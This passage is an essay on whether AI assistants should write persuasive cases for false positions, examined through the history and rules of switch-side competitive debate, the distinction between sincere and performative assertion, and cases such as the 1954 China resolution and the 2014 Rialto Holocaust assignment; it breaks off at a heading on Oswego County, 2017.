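# Should AI assistants argue for false positions? What competitive debate can and cannot teach

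## Debating an assigned side, and asking an assistant to do it

In competitive debate, two sides argue for and against a fixed statement in front of a judge. Schools and universities run it in many formats, and in most of them the tournament assigns students a side, which they argue whether or not they believe it. A round or two later, they may have to argue the opposite. Teachers have disagreed for about seventy years over whether this trains judgment or sophistry. People now give a similar task to AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. They ask for a persuasive case for a position, sometimes one that the evidence has already refuted.

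A college student who has just joined her debate team thinks a carbon tax is a sensible way to slow global warming, but her tournament assigns her to oppose one in the next round. Another person asks an AI assistant for a persuasive essay arguing that vaccines cause autism. Epidemiologists have looked for that link in very large groups of children and have not found it. Someone could defend the request for the essay with the reasons debate coaches give for assigning sides, but judging whether those reasons apply requires knowing what the student's task involves.

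### How a switch-side round works

In switch-side debate, each team must argue for a statement in some rounds and against it in others. The statement is called a resolution or, in some formats, a motion. The affirmative side defends it and the negative side opposes it. Wording a resolution takes a good deal of work. The Cross Examination Debate Association, which organises college debate in the United States, had a committee draft several climate resolutions for its 2024 ballot (CEDA, 2024). One called on the federal government to adopt a domestic climate policy and named a "market-based instrument" as one form it could take. A carbon tax is one such instrument.

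Students usually know the resolution long before the tournament, but they have to prepare both sides of it. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), which governs many American school tournaments, both members of a two-person policy debate team must argue both sides. Organisers assign the sides before each round. In Public Forum, another two-against-two format, the team that wins a coin toss just before the round gets first choice of side or speaking order.

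To help beginners prepare, CEDA publishes files of arguments and quotations, including a pair on the carbon tax compiled by Neil Butt of James Madison University. In *Carbon Tax Aff* (2024), the default plan starts the tax at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide and raises it by five percent a year above inflation until 2050. Debaters can claim benefits such as less warming, less acidic oceans, cleaner air and a smaller federal debt. *Carbon Tax Neg* (2024) replies that the tax would raise energy bills, fall hardest on poor households and coal regions, and achieve little if other countries did not follow. Both files quote the same 2019 Tax Foundation paper by Kyle Pomerleau and Elke Asen. The affirmative file uses the paper's finding that carbon pricing can cut emissions significantly, while the negative file uses its estimate that a $50 tax, with nothing done to offset it, would take nearly 2 percent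 of after-tax income from the poorest fifth of taxpayers and about 1.4 percent from the top 1 percent.

Once a policy debate round begins, the speeches follow the order in the table. The high-school times come from the National Speech & Debate Association, and the college times come from the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026). The tasks follow the outline that the debate coach A.C. Snider wrote for University of Vermont students in *A Policy Debate*.

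| Speech | High school | College | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Show a problem that present policy will not solve, propose a plan, argue that the plan will work |
| First negative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Attack that case, argue that the plan would do damage, perhaps offer a better alternative |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Answer the attacks and raise any last new issues for the affirmative |
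| Second negative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Press the attack and raise any last new issues for the negative |
| First negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Cover the issues that the previous speaker left |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Answer everything the negative has raised |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Pick the issues the negative is winning and weigh them for the judge |
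| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Do the same for the affirmative |

After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. The rebuttals are for contesting arguments already made. In *Article XI* of its state tournament rules, the California High School Speech Association tells judges to disregard new arguments in rebuttals, though a debater may still answer a point that an opponent first raised in the speech just before. Without a rule like this, a team could save its best argument until nobody had time to reply.

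At the National Debate Tournament, the judge must name either the affirmative or the negative as sole winner, and a coin toss decides the result if the judge takes too long. The winner is the team that argued better, which may not be the team with the better policy. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, a guide for volunteers, tells judges to keep their own views of the topic out of the decision and to explain it by pointing to arguments from the round. The textbook passage in Macmillan's *Formal Debates* more bluntly describes such debates, like lawsuits, as attempts to win a case and not to get at the truth. Butt's negative file gives beginners an argument to use if the affirmative pads its plan with extra measures. They can reply that real lawmakers may do whatever makes the best policy, but debaters must leave each other something to argue about.

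In a later round the student may be assigned the affirmative and have to propose the tax she has just attacked. Tournaments handle this switch differently. The *Article XI* rules specify only that a team may have to uphold either side in any round. In the knockout stage of the National Debate Tournament, two teams that have already met must trade sides if they are paired again. Parliamentary debate in California uses a new resolution every round, so a student there changes sides without having to answer her own earlier speech.

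### What the student is meant to gain

*The Project and Switch Side Debate*, a 2009 University of Georgia blog post, makes an educational case for debating an assigned side: debaters who have to advocate an unfamiliar position learn how it works, and they become better at defending their own beliefs because they have examined the other side. The author thinks this holds even for offensive arguments, which are easier to refute after one has argued for them.

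The first gain for the student with the carbon tax is practice in finding reasons, since her own opinions will not supply the case against it. She may come to understand her opponents better by discovering that some of them worry about heating bills in poor households and are not indifferent to the climate. She also has to consider whether she still wants the tax if it costs the poor a larger share of their income, and she might decide she wants it only with a rebate. She may end up supporting the tax as firmly as ever, but with a clearer idea of which version she supports and what would change her mind.

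All of these benefits go to the person who argues. The National Speech & Debate Association says it aims to make students "more effective advocates for the things they believe in". Nobody justifies the round by its effect on the judge's beliefs about carbon taxes, and the exercise would not have failed if the judge came to favor the weaker policy.

The same method is also used to help listeners. Mitchell (2010), in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, describes United States government agencies that have built structured debates into intelligence assessment and policy planning. Hearing several sides of a hard question is supposed to help officials make better decisions. This defence of debate depends on listeners hearing several sides, while the case for debate as training for speakers does not.

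### Saying something without asserting it

When the student tells the judge that a carbon tax would ruin companies, nobody in the room thinks she is giving her own opinion. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a statement that the speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. An assertion is performative when speaker and hearer both understand that it does not directly express what the speaker thinks, as with the student's claim.

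When a friend asks the student over dinner what she thinks and she answers that the country needs a carbon tax, she is making a sincere assertion. Her speech against the tax the next morning is performative. The same distinction applies to an assistant. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism and the assistant replies that they do not, the reply is sincere. If the user instead requests a persuasive essay arguing that they do, the essay is performative, and by Anthropic's definition it is not a lie, whether or not the model adds a note that the content does not reflect its view. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likens such speech to playing devil's advocate or another character.

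The wording of a sentence does not show which kind of assertion it is. "Vaccines cause autism" could be either, depending on what the people involved know about why it was written. Under the definition, the assistant is not lying to the user when it writes the essay, but whether it should write the essay is a separate question, which Anthropic handles under its principles on harm.

### Four kinds of position

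People ask assistants to argue one side of quite different kinds of questions. Many are about contested policies or values, such as whether to tax carbon or whether liberty matters more than equality. Informed people disagree on these questions, often while accepting much of the same evidence, as in the two carbon-tax files.

A user might instead want the case for a minority scientific hypothesis, a factual claim that most specialists doubt but that the evidence has not refuted. For example, most astronomers explain the motions of stars in galaxies by dark matter that nobody has seen directly, while a few propose that gravity behaves differently where it is very weak. Such hypotheses usually fail, but occasionally one succeeds, as continental drift did after most geologists had rejected it for decades following Alfred Wegener's proposal in 1912.

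The claim that the Earth is flat is a settled falsehood, meaning a factual claim that the evidence has refuted, and it is fairly harmless. A reader who came to believe it would be badly wrong about astronomy but would probably not hurt anyone. The claim that vaccines cause autism is also a settled falsehood, but believing it can lead to people being harmed. A parent who believes it may refuse the measles vaccine, and their child or another child nearby may then catch measles.

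Some requests do not fit neatly under one of these headings. An essay against compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren defends a contested policy position, but the writer could base it on parental liberty or on the claim that vaccines cause autism. The second version would use a dangerous falsehood to support a respectable conclusion. Debaters face the same problem. CEDA's affirmative file includes replies to opponents who argue that global warming is natural and not caused by humans. Still, the resolutions themselves are mostly judgments about policy or values. The National Speech & Debate Association uses policy judgments for policy debate and value judgments for Lincoln-Douglas, its one-against-one format. The familiar defence of arguing an assigned side developed around questions like the carbon tax, which are very different from an essay that blames vaccines for autism.

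### What changes when an assistant writes the essay

Even if the topic stayed the same, handing the work to an assistant would alter the exercise in at least four ways.

One difference is who does the reasoning. A debate student reads the evidence, chooses among the arguments, and has to answer questions about them. The user of an assistant can get a finished case by typing one sentence. If the benefits of arguing the other side go to whoever works out the argument, does the user get any of them? Does it matter whether the user then criticises the essay, rewrites it, or just hands it in?

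A debater also faces an opponent. In a high-school policy round, each team has 26 minutes of speeches and every incentive to find flaws in the other's case. The assistant's essay is a one-sided text, an argument presented without an opponent's reply. Could a caveat at the top take the opponent's place, or could a second essay for the other side, if the reader has to ask for it?

The audience changes too. A debate judge knows that the sides were assigned, and a user who asks for an essay knows what they requested. But the user can post the essay online or send it to a relative, where it reaches a third-party reader who does not know how it came to exist. Is the essay still a performative assertion for that reader? If the reader takes it as somebody's honest opinion, who is responsible for the mistake?

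Finally, an assistant can produce an almost unlimited number of essays. A student gives a debate speech once, usually to a handful of people, and needs hours to prepare another, while an assistant can write a hundred versions of the vaccine essay in an afternoon, each for a different readership. Anthropic observes that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than if one person did so. Does that worry extend to views the model does not hold but will argue for on request? And if a single essay would do little damage, how many can an assistant write before that is no longer a good reason to write another?

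## The argument over whether debating both sides is ethical

In the fifth century BC, Greek teachers of public speaking trained pupils to argue both sides of a question, and other Greeks objected. Ancient writers credit Protagoras, the most famous of these teachers, with the view that every question has two opposing arguments, or *dissoi logoi*. Aristotle says that Protagoras promised to make the weaker argument the stronger, and that people were right to resent it. Mitchell is more sympathetic, describing *dissoi logoi* as a way to air several sides of a hard question so that people think about it. He treats modern switch-side debate as a continuation of the practice.

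Plato made the classic case against rhetoric in his dialogue *Gorgias*. The orator Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded sick people to accept treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. Socrates leads him to admit that an orator gives a crowd belief without knowledge, and that he can out-argue a doctor only in front of people who know no medicine. Gorgias presumably believed the patients needed the treatment. Plato's objection would apply equally to sincere speakers like him, because their listeners have no way to check what they hear.

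In Rome in 155 BC, the Greek philosopher Carneades reportedly spoke for justice one day and against it the next, and the elder Cato wanted him out of the city. A century later Cicero, who belonged to the same sceptical school, defended arguing both sides in the *Tusculan Disputations*. He wrote that it is the only way to find the most probable view of a question and that it is excellent practice in speaking. Modern teachers still defend debate on the same two grounds, that it helps listeners and trains speakers.

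### The China resolution

American teachers took up the question of whether debating both sides is ethical after the autumn of 1954, when the college debate topic was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. The country still recognised the Nationalists on Taiwan, the fighting in Korea had stopped only the year before, and Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing officials and soldiers of communist sympathies. Time reported that the Speech Association of America, which picked the annual topic, liked it to be lively. In a switch-side tournament, every team would have to argue for recognition about half the time.

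Several colleges banned the topic. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954) named three federal academies among them: West Point, Annapolis and the Merchant Marine Academy. Four state teachers' colleges in Nebraska also banned it, and the president of the Kearney college objected that students would "spend half their time arguing the Communist side". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Debating Danger* (1954), the colleges that refused dismissed the arguments for China as Soviet propaganda.

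Old Gold & Black's *'See It Now' May Picture Winstead* (1954), a page of reports from Wake Forest College's student newspaper, gives the official reasons. The Army did not want cadets debating a controversial subject on which the country already had a policy, and West Point proposed farm subsidies instead. The New York Times pointed out that farm subsidies were also controversial and that the policy on them was more than twenty years old. The Navy thought that arguing the affirmative amounted to upholding the communist party line. It also feared that people would misrepresent the midshipmen and that communists would use their speeches as propaganda. A member of Congress warned a Duke University debater against arguing the affirmative because "quotations from your statements may embarrass you for the rest of your life". Roanoke College reportedly refused to argue that side because it was dangerous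 for students if congressmen were going to take such positions.

Princeton's debaters called the bans "an ominous imitation of the methods of the Kremlin". President Eisenhower thought the cadets should be free to debate the topic because they were students as well as servicemen, Time reported, but the academies did not lift the bans that week. In April 1955 West Point hosted the National Debate Tournament, on the China resolution, but did not compete. It was the first time the academy had not competed since the tournament began, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Enters West Point Debate; Academy Team Does Not Compete*.

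Most people who fought the bans were defending free speech. The communication scholars Greene and Hicks note in *Debating Conviction* that the question of whether students should argue against their own beliefs stayed in the background that year. Still, the people who refused the topic had noticed a problem that matters for the later dispute. The congressman worried about what somebody else might do with the Duke student's words years afterwards, not that a debate judge would mistake the student for a communist. Everyone in the room knows that a debate speech is an exercise, but that does not help much once a newspaper prints one sentence of it.

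One remedy was to broadcast a debate with an explanation of why the students were making these speeches. Edward R. Murrow's television programme *See It Now* filmed Princeton and Temple debating the resolution and planned to show the debate alongside interviews about the bans.

### Murphy's objection and the replies

In January 1957 Richard Murphy published "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides" in *The Speech Teacher*, and the argument moved from the topic to the student. Theodore Roosevelt had made a rougher version of the complaint in his 1913 autobiography. He had no sympathy with contests that assigned students a side whether or not they believed in it, and he wanted colleges to turn out "young men with ardent convictions on the side of the right". Murphy was more careful. He had nothing against studying both sides. He wanted students to study and discuss a question until they knew what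 they thought, and only then to speak on it in public. His case against making them switch comes to this:

1. A debate speech is a form of public speaking.
2. Anyone who makes a public statement commits themselves to it, and so ought to believe it.
3. A student who has to argue both sides cannot believe both.
4. So a tournament that admits only students who will switch is requiring them to do something wrong.

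The argument applies just as well to a student who has to oppose a carbon tax, because it does not depend on communism or on the position being false or dangerous.

Murphy had some grounds for treating a debate speech as public speaking, since debaters take a current policy question, quote evidence about it and try to persuade a listener. Nicholas Cripe answered him in the same journal that September with "Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical", and George Dell followed in January 1958 with "In Defense of Debating Both Sides". As Greene and Hicks describe the defenders' position, debate was a teaching laboratory, a safe place for trying out arguments and beliefs. The words "in Tournaments" in Cripe's title matter because tournament debaters had a different audience. College debaters had once spoken to large partisan crowds, but by the 1950s a tournament round usually had a single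 expert judge, who would not take an assigned speech for the student's own opinion.

The reply works for a speech in a debate round, but it doesn't defend a student who gives the same speech at a town meeting without saying the position was assigned.

 

Murphy's principle that a "public statement is a public commitment" has obvious exceptions. A defence lawyer addresses a jury in public, and nobody thinks she has vouched for her client's innocence. Murphy could answer that jurors know what a defence lawyer's job is. But if that knowledge excuses the lawyer, it also excuses the debater, because a debate judge knows what a debater's job is. The audience's understanding cannot settle Roosevelt's worry about character, which is that people who practise arguing for anything may stop caring which side is right. That is partly a question of fact, and experimenters have since studied how arguing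 a side affects the person arguing.

Douglas Ehninger, who joined the dispute in 1958, had a different view of what a debater commits to. *Decision by Debate* (1963), a textbook he wrote with Wayne Brockriede, describes debate as a cooperative way of reaching a decision, in which two sides build the strongest opposing cases they can and leave the verdict to a third party. On this view, a debater owes her opponents and the judge fair argument and acceptance of the result. She can meet both obligations while doubting the conclusion she argues for, but she would violate them if she faked a quotation.

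Murphy's conclusion also depends on students being forced to switch sides, which tournaments did not need to do. Greene and Hicks mention that some tournaments let a college bring four debaters, two for each side, as long as the numbers balanced, so a student with strong convictions could stay on one side all weekend. Defenders of compulsory switching have to explain why it should be required rather than just offered. Perhaps the students who would never choose to switch have the most to learn from it. That is a reasonable argument for a general rule, but it leaves room for exceptions. Even the University of Georgia post in favour of switching accepts that a student might refuse as a matter of conscience to argue that slavery was good, though it says she should still argue both for and against cutting the country's nuclear weapons.

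By 1964 Donald Klopf and James McCroskey considered the matter closed, and titled an article "Debating Both Sides Ethical? Controversy Pau!" (*Pau* is Hawaiian for "finished".) It was more or less closed among debaters, who had accepted switching sides as part of the game well before theorists agreed on a justification for it.

Dennis Day offered the most ambitious justification two years later, in "The Ethics of Democratic Debate". According to Greene and Hicks, Day thought democracy was in danger from "true believers" who rise to power with too much conviction. His remedy was to make students argue against their own convictions, so that they would learn to put other people's beliefs into words and shift their loyalty from particular policies to debate as a way of making decisions.

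Day's argument has a gap. A student can be devoted to debate while speaking only for what she believes, just as a citizen can be devoted to fair elections without ever voting for the other party. The argument also depends on the claim that some views will go unheard unless people who reject them speak up for them. This is sometimes true. If everyone in a seminar favours a carbon tax, the seminar will not hear the case against it unless someone volunteers to make it. But that only gives someone a reason to argue for a view they reject when it lacks an advocate and others can answer, not when it already has plenty of advocates.

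### Speech without conviction

Greene and Hicks returned to the dispute in a 2005 article, "Lost Convictions". They saw Day's argument as a product of the Cold War, when American liberals pointed to free speech as what separated their country from totalitarian ones, and debate became a way to demonstrate it. They also saw switching sides as a lesson in social class. A debater learns detachment from her opinions, much as a trainee art critic learns to set aside her enjoyment of a painting and take pleasure in assessing it. Professionals and analysts claim authority on the basis of that detachment. Greene and Hicks objected that switching sides trains people for one liberal idea of democracy and presents it as the only one, but they did not conclude that students should argue only for what they believe.

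The history does not show that debating both sides is wrong. Princeton's debaters had good reasons to oppose the bans, even if others later used debate to advertise America. Eric English and colleagues replied in 2007 that arguing both sides breaks down the habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them", and that the defence of the China topic may have helped to rein in McCarthy. Greene and Hicks call this a heroic story, with some justification, since McCarthy had already been through the damaging Army hearings before the debate season started.

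Lawrence Grandpre, whose work they discuss, raises a harder objection. He argues that when debaters separate arguments from the people who make them, Black suffering becomes a point for or against somebody's plan. White students can even use Black radical writers to beat Black opponents. A reply like Cripe's does not answer this objection, because the judge may fully understand that the speech is an exercise and the student across the room may still have good reason to mind hearing her family's history used to win a ballot.

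Debaters soon began using the 2005 article too. *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debate coaches' blog The 3NR, explains that teams quote the article in rounds as evidence against switching sides, and it collects passages to read in reply.

Star Muir had already defended switching sides on moral grounds in 1993. Steiner and Panetta (2021), in *Policy Debate Training*, rely on him for the claim that students who know they will have to switch take a less personal attitude to either side. On this view, a student who argues only one side identifies with it and comes to see the other as something to discredit. Muir answered the charge of relativism by arguing that a debater can try out a belief without the moral consequences of acting on it. Casey Harrigan continued this line in "Against Dogmatism" (2008), defending switching as a way of testing convictions. Parcher, in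 *Evaluation Report*, went further and called switching one of the few educational tools with everything that values education requires, though he was writing as director of the Georgetown debate programme under review. These claims are largely predictions about students, and studies of debate training can check some of them.

Another group of defenders answers Murphy by saying that debate is a game, so a debater who argues a side she doesn't believe is no more a liar than a poker player who bluffs. Rief and Schrader (2021) contrast this view with the idea of debate as civic education, and cite both Muir and the Vermont coach A.C. Snider for the game view. In *Twenty Years of Gaming* (McGee, 2003), a journal forum on Snider's influence, Snider replied to people who thought debate too important to be "just" a game that perhaps they had never seen the World Cup. He also said that he had only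 described what debate already was. He observed that even a team that rejects the usual policy argument and offers poetry or a personal story is almost always still trying to win.

Defenders who use the comparison with poker to explain why the student is not lying still need a reason for a university to pay for her to debate. They go back to the claim that debating forms better thinkers and citizens, but then they have to accept that a game can form bad habits too. Critics inside college debate say it does, complaining that it rewards tricks over careful research.

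### Reasoning with an agenda

In October 2019 the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian brought the dispute to a wider public with an opinion piece in The New York Times. They called school debate "an exercise not in deliberation but in reasoning with an agenda", as quoted in a reply by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching site at the University of Texas. They objected that the student starts from a conclusion and looks for reasons, and never has to ask what she ought to believe. This complaint differs from Murphy's because he would have been satisfied with a debater who sincerely believed in her side, even though she could still be reasoning with an agenda.

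Ellis and Hovagimian prefer the Ethics Bowl, a competition in which students work out their own answer to a contentious moral case and defend it. The teams do not have to disagree. Judges give credit for thoughtful answers to objections, so a team can do well by admitting that the other side has a point.

Ethics Unwrapped answers that debaters who spend a season arguing both sides learn which arguments hold up. It fairly points out that Ellis and Hovagimian named politicians who used to debate, including Ted Cruz and Elizabeth Warren, but gave no evidence that these politicians reason worse than those who never debated. It blames partisan politics on self-serving bias, the tendency to gather and remember information that suits us. But it offers no evidence that debaters are less biased than other people, and it concedes that the bias may lead them to ignore what debate taught them.

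Steiner and Panetta, who teach at the University of Georgia, think the critics looked only at tournament speeches. Policy debaters spend months researching one topic. They have to listen closely, because judges mark them on how directly they answer their opponents. They also aren't always limited to a yes or no position. On a motion to legalise recreational drugs, the negative team might propose a different way of legalising them. At squad meetings, students and coaches discuss each argument's strengths and weaknesses, and a student may change her mind.

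This is a good defence of belonging to a debate team but a weaker defence of the speeches, since students seem to do their deliberating in the squad room. A student can argue for a tax in the morning and against it in the afternoon without ever deciding whether there should be one. The Ethics Bowl has the opposite weakness, because a student who defends her own conclusion may never have to build the best case against it. Ethics Unwrapped sensibly treats both competitions as worth having.

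### Hearing it from a believer

Both sides of this argument can draw on the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people who know only their own side of a case do not properly know even that, and he praised Cicero for studying his opponent's case at least as hard as his own. But he also thought students should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest", and not only from their own teachers, who would present them along with the refutations.

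An assigned debater falls between Mill's teacher and his believer. She wants to win, so she will not deliberately weaken the case, but she picks arguments that work on judges, which may not be the ones that move people who hold the view. In a round on the carbon tax, she will probably talk about the after-tax income of the poorest fifth, because she has a figure for it. A coal miner might talk about what happened to the next town when its mine closed. Someone who has heard only the debater could misunderstand opponents of the tax without realizing it.

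Mill accepted substitutes for real opponents. If nobody opposed an important truth, he wanted people to imagine opponents and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He expected more and more questions to be settled as knowledge improved. He welcomed this, but thought people would understand settled truths less well once nobody challenged them, so he wanted teachers to find a way to make the difficulties feel as real as an eager opponent could. His models were Socrates's dialogues and the disputations of medieval universities, in which people answered each other's arguments.

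So Mill's argument does not rule out assigning someone to defend a settled falsehood, but it makes an assigned advocate the second choice, for when no sincere one is available. People who sincerely believe that vaccines cause autism are easy to find. A nurse might still sensibly prefer to rehearse with a colleague before she meets a frightened parent. She knows the colleague is playing a role, and she provides the reply herself.

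### What the defence takes for granted

Murphy's critics had in mind questions like China policy, debated in front of tournament judges with another team waiting to speak. Their arguments depend on the question being open, the audience knowing that the sides were assigned, and somebody replying. The question is no longer open if the topic changes from a carbon tax to the claim that vaccines cause autism.

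Researchers have already found the most probable view here, so hearing both sides is not needed to find it, as Cicero hoped. Much of Day's argument doesn't apply either, because someone who trusts very large studies of children is not a fanatic in need of a cure. Debating both sides still gives people practice in speaking, and Mill's reason for making people work to understand what they already accept still holds.

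The defenders whom Steiner and Panetta cite say debaters should prepare the best case they can from the available facts. An opponent of the carbon tax can do that honestly, because the tax has real costs and economists have estimated them. Even the best honest case for the vaccine claim would lose, so a writer who wants to make it persuasive has to leave out the large studies or misdescribe them. The debate convention does not excuse this, because the judge knows that the speaker may not believe her conclusion but still expects the studies she quotes to be real and fairly quoted.

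The other two assumptions can still hold when the position is false. A class can know that a student defending a flat Earth was assigned that side, and another student can answer her. Even strangers might guess it was an exercise, because the claim is so odd. They would be much less likely to guess that about the vaccine claim, since so many people make it in earnest.

Even when a question is open, an audience may not know that the speakers are debaters or hear both sides. In 2008 the United States Environmental Protection Agency hosted a series of policy debates between college teams, and Steiner and Panetta report that the agency found the arguments useful in its deliberations. The officials knew they were watching debaters, and they heard both sides. If an official had received only the text of the affirmative speeches, with no note of where they came from, she would have been reading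 a one-sided case that its writers might not have believed.

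## What debate rules exclude, and school assignments that failed

Murphy's critics could assume that a debate question was open because tournament organisers tried to choose open questions, as they still do. The NCFCA, a Christian debate league in the United States, defines a resolution as an "arguable assertion" (*Resolution*, 2025). In Congressional Debate, a format modelled on the American legislature, students write their own bills. The National Speech & Debate Association tells them to pick topics that have substantive arguments on both sides and that the real Congress might take up, and it can reject a bill that seriously departs from its guidelines.

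Fuller advice comes from the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), where four teams of two share each debate, two teams to a side. Senior judges compiled the text of WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) for the 2015 championships. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for 2026, so some details may have changed. The older text's checklist for people who set motions starts with balance, meaning that both sides should be equally able to win. The setters have to do more than count the arguments on each side. They have to imagine the debate running through all four teams and ask whether the answer to a powerful argument is as easy to find and explain as the argument itself. They should also drop a motion if the opposition could propose an obviously better middle course.

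"The Earth is flat" would clearly fail this test. The claim that vaccines cause autism is a less obvious case, because two teams who had never read the studies might have a close debate about it. WUDC warns that a motion can be balanced among novices and lopsided among experienced debaters, so it asks setters to check the balance at every skill level in the tournament. Otherwise, a settled question can look open because nobody in the room knows the answer.

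In the checklist, WUDC also tells setters to avoid motions that would deeply offend and distress participants. It puts no subject entirely off limits, and it praises debaters for setting aside their own commitments to argue about controversial topics. Its example of a motion to avoid is one where students could do well only by arguing that abortion is murder, when some of the women who have to hear or make that argument may have had abortions. This is close to Grandpre's complaint about Black suffering as debate material, and WUDC deals with it when choosing the motion.

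### Truisms and wild claims

Even a good motion can lead to a bad debate, because the first speaker decides what its words mean. Debaters call a definition a truism if it leaves the other side nothing to deny. In one of WUDC's worked examples, the motion is that prisoners should be allowed to vote, and the first speaker defines it as giving the vote to wrongly accused prisoners after their release, which hardly anyone could oppose. The judge should let the next speaker reject that definition and argue about actual prisoners. After the second speech, other teams may change the subject of the debate only if the position is true or untrue by definition, unconscionable or impossible to argue.

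WUDC asks judges to assess factual claims as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This voter reads the newspapers closely, has no fixed view on the motion and does not fall for sophistry. Such a voter gives little or no weight to a seriously implausible claim, such as that Syria is in South America.

The rules keep out only the wildest falsehoods and rely on opponents to catch the believable ones. Judges have to ignore their specialist knowledge, so an epidemiologist on the panel should not mark down a false claim about vaccines that a newspaper reader would find plausible. The other teams have to refute it, but they have had fifteen minutes to prepare, with no internet, and may not know how. WUDC says that speakers cannot expect judges to refute even a seriously implausible claim for them.

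### A doubtful conclusion and a false quotation

American school debaters read quotations aloud, so their rules cover evidence in more detail. The National Speech & Debate Association defines evidence as material, such as facts or statistics, that a debater can attribute to a specific, authoritative source. Anything without a source counts as the student's own opinion. Students may offer opinions they do not hold, but they are responsible for every quotation they use, including those from someone else's file.

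The association punishes distortion and the use of non-existent evidence most severely. A debater distorts evidence by adding or removing words so that the author's conclusion changes significantly, for example by cutting the word "not". Evidence counts as non-existent if the debater invented the quotation, or if the quotation is real but the debater cannot or will not produce the source when asked. A team that commits either offence loses the round and is disqualified from the tournament, although it may avoid disqualification if it finds the missing source within the time allowed for a protest. In serious cases, the association can inform the school or revoke the student's membership.

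A debater who commits a lesser offence loses only the round. One such offence is clipping, which means skipping parts of a passage while claiming to have read it in full. Another is quoting a view that an author describes only to reject, as though the author held it. An opponent can stop the round by formally alleging distortion, invention or clipping, but loses if the judge finds no violation.

Suppose the student from the debate team is opposing the carbon tax. She may say that the tax would be a disaster for poor families, even if she thinks a rebate would easily fix the problem. She may also quote the Tax Foundation's estimate that it would cost the poorest fifth nearly 2 percent of their after-tax income, but if she changes the figure to 12 percent, she is disqualified. The exercise excuses her only from believing her conclusion, which is performative, so what she tells the judge about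 the Tax Foundation's findings is still a sincere assertion.

Debaters seem to have made roughly the same distinction long before the current rules. *Debate community perceptions of the ethicality of evidence use* reports a questionnaire that Marjorie Keeshan, a University of Kansas graduate student, gave in 1977 to 624 high-school and 150 college debaters at three summer institutes and two college tournaments. They read ten short stories about what a debater did and rated each on seven-point scales. Adding the ratings for fair, honest and ethical gives a score from 3 (most ethical) to 21 (least ethical).

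| What the debater does | High school | College | Seen as frequent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents evidence during a round | 20.1 | 20.5 | No |
| Changes the date of a source | 19.9 | 20.0 | Neutral in high school, no in college |
| Writes up evidence he has only heard about and adds a name and date | 18.6 | 20.0 | No |
| Quotes an argument that the author went on to refute | 15.8 | 17.0 | Yes |
| Reads an ambiguous sentence as the opposite of the author's view | 15.3 | 16.0 | Yes |
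| Uses a teammate's evidence after seeing proof that it is false | 14.5 | 12.3 | No in high school, yes in college |
| Borrows evidence from another school | 11.6 | 8.6 | Yes |
| Paraphrases without changing the basic meaning | 10.7 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Accuses opponents of fabrication without proof | 9.0 | 8.9 | No |
| Gives only an author's name and a date | 8.5 | 10.0 | Yes |

Both groups thought that inventing evidence and misusing real evidence were wrong, but they judged invention more harshly and thought it was rarer. They considered misuse frequent, and it is also harder to catch because the quotation really is in the source. The students were less strict about passing on evidence that someone else had fabricated. College debaters were neutral about a student who kept using a teammate's evidence after seeing proof that it was false, though today's rules would not excuse that student.

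The frequencies are impressions, not counts. Fewer than half the people at one of the institutes and at the two college tournaments returned the form, and those who cared about ethics may have been more likely to return it. Formal rules can't explain much of the agreement. Only 63 of the 140 college debaters who answered the question said they knew what was in the American Forensic Association's code of ethics, and according to Keeshan, the association had never used its procedure for punishing violations.

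These rules have a gap that matters when one side is a settled falsehood. They require a student to quote her sources faithfully but do little to ensure that the sources are right, so a student who accurately quoted a crank would probably escape a charge of distortion. She also doesn't have to mention the studies that count against her, since her opponents are supposed to do that. Tournaments mostly avoid the problem by choosing topics with respectable evidence on both sides. A school loses that protection if it picks a topic without such evidence.

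### Rialto, 2014

In the spring of 2014, the school district in Rialto, California, asked about 2,000 eighth-graders to write an argumentative essay on whether they believed the Holocaust was a real event or "merely a political scheme created to influence public emotion and gain wealth". The district supplied three sources. Two were ordinary reference pages from History.com and About.com, and the third came from a website that called the gassings a hoax and Anne Frank's diary a fake.

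When the San Bernardino Sun reported on the assignment that May, a school board member defended it as practice in critical thinking that let pupils come to their own conclusions. The district said no pupil had denied the Holocaust. The newspaper then obtained the essays and found dozens in which pupils denied or doubted it. One pupil wrote that the evidence was strong enough to persuade them that the Holocaust was a hoax. A teacher praised one such essay for supporting its claim with evidence.

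The pupil deserved the praise by the standard the teacher was applying, having taken a position, found support for it in the reading that adults had assigned, and cited it. The evidence was false, but the pupil had not misquoted the website, so the essay might even have passed the National Speech & Debate Association's test for distortion.

Another reason the usual defence of debate does not fit Rialto is that nobody was assigned a side. The instructions asked pupils what they believed, so a pupil who denied the Holocaust was supposed to be making a sincere assertion. The essays would have been easier to treat as an exercise if the district had ordered half the class to argue for denial, though that would have been a terrible assignment too.

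The district withdrew the task, apologised and arranged staff training at the Museum of Tolerance in Los Angeles. The essays cannot show how many pupils came away believing what they had written. Some may have doubted the Holocaust already, and others may have picked whichever handout was easiest to summarise.

### Oswego County, 2017

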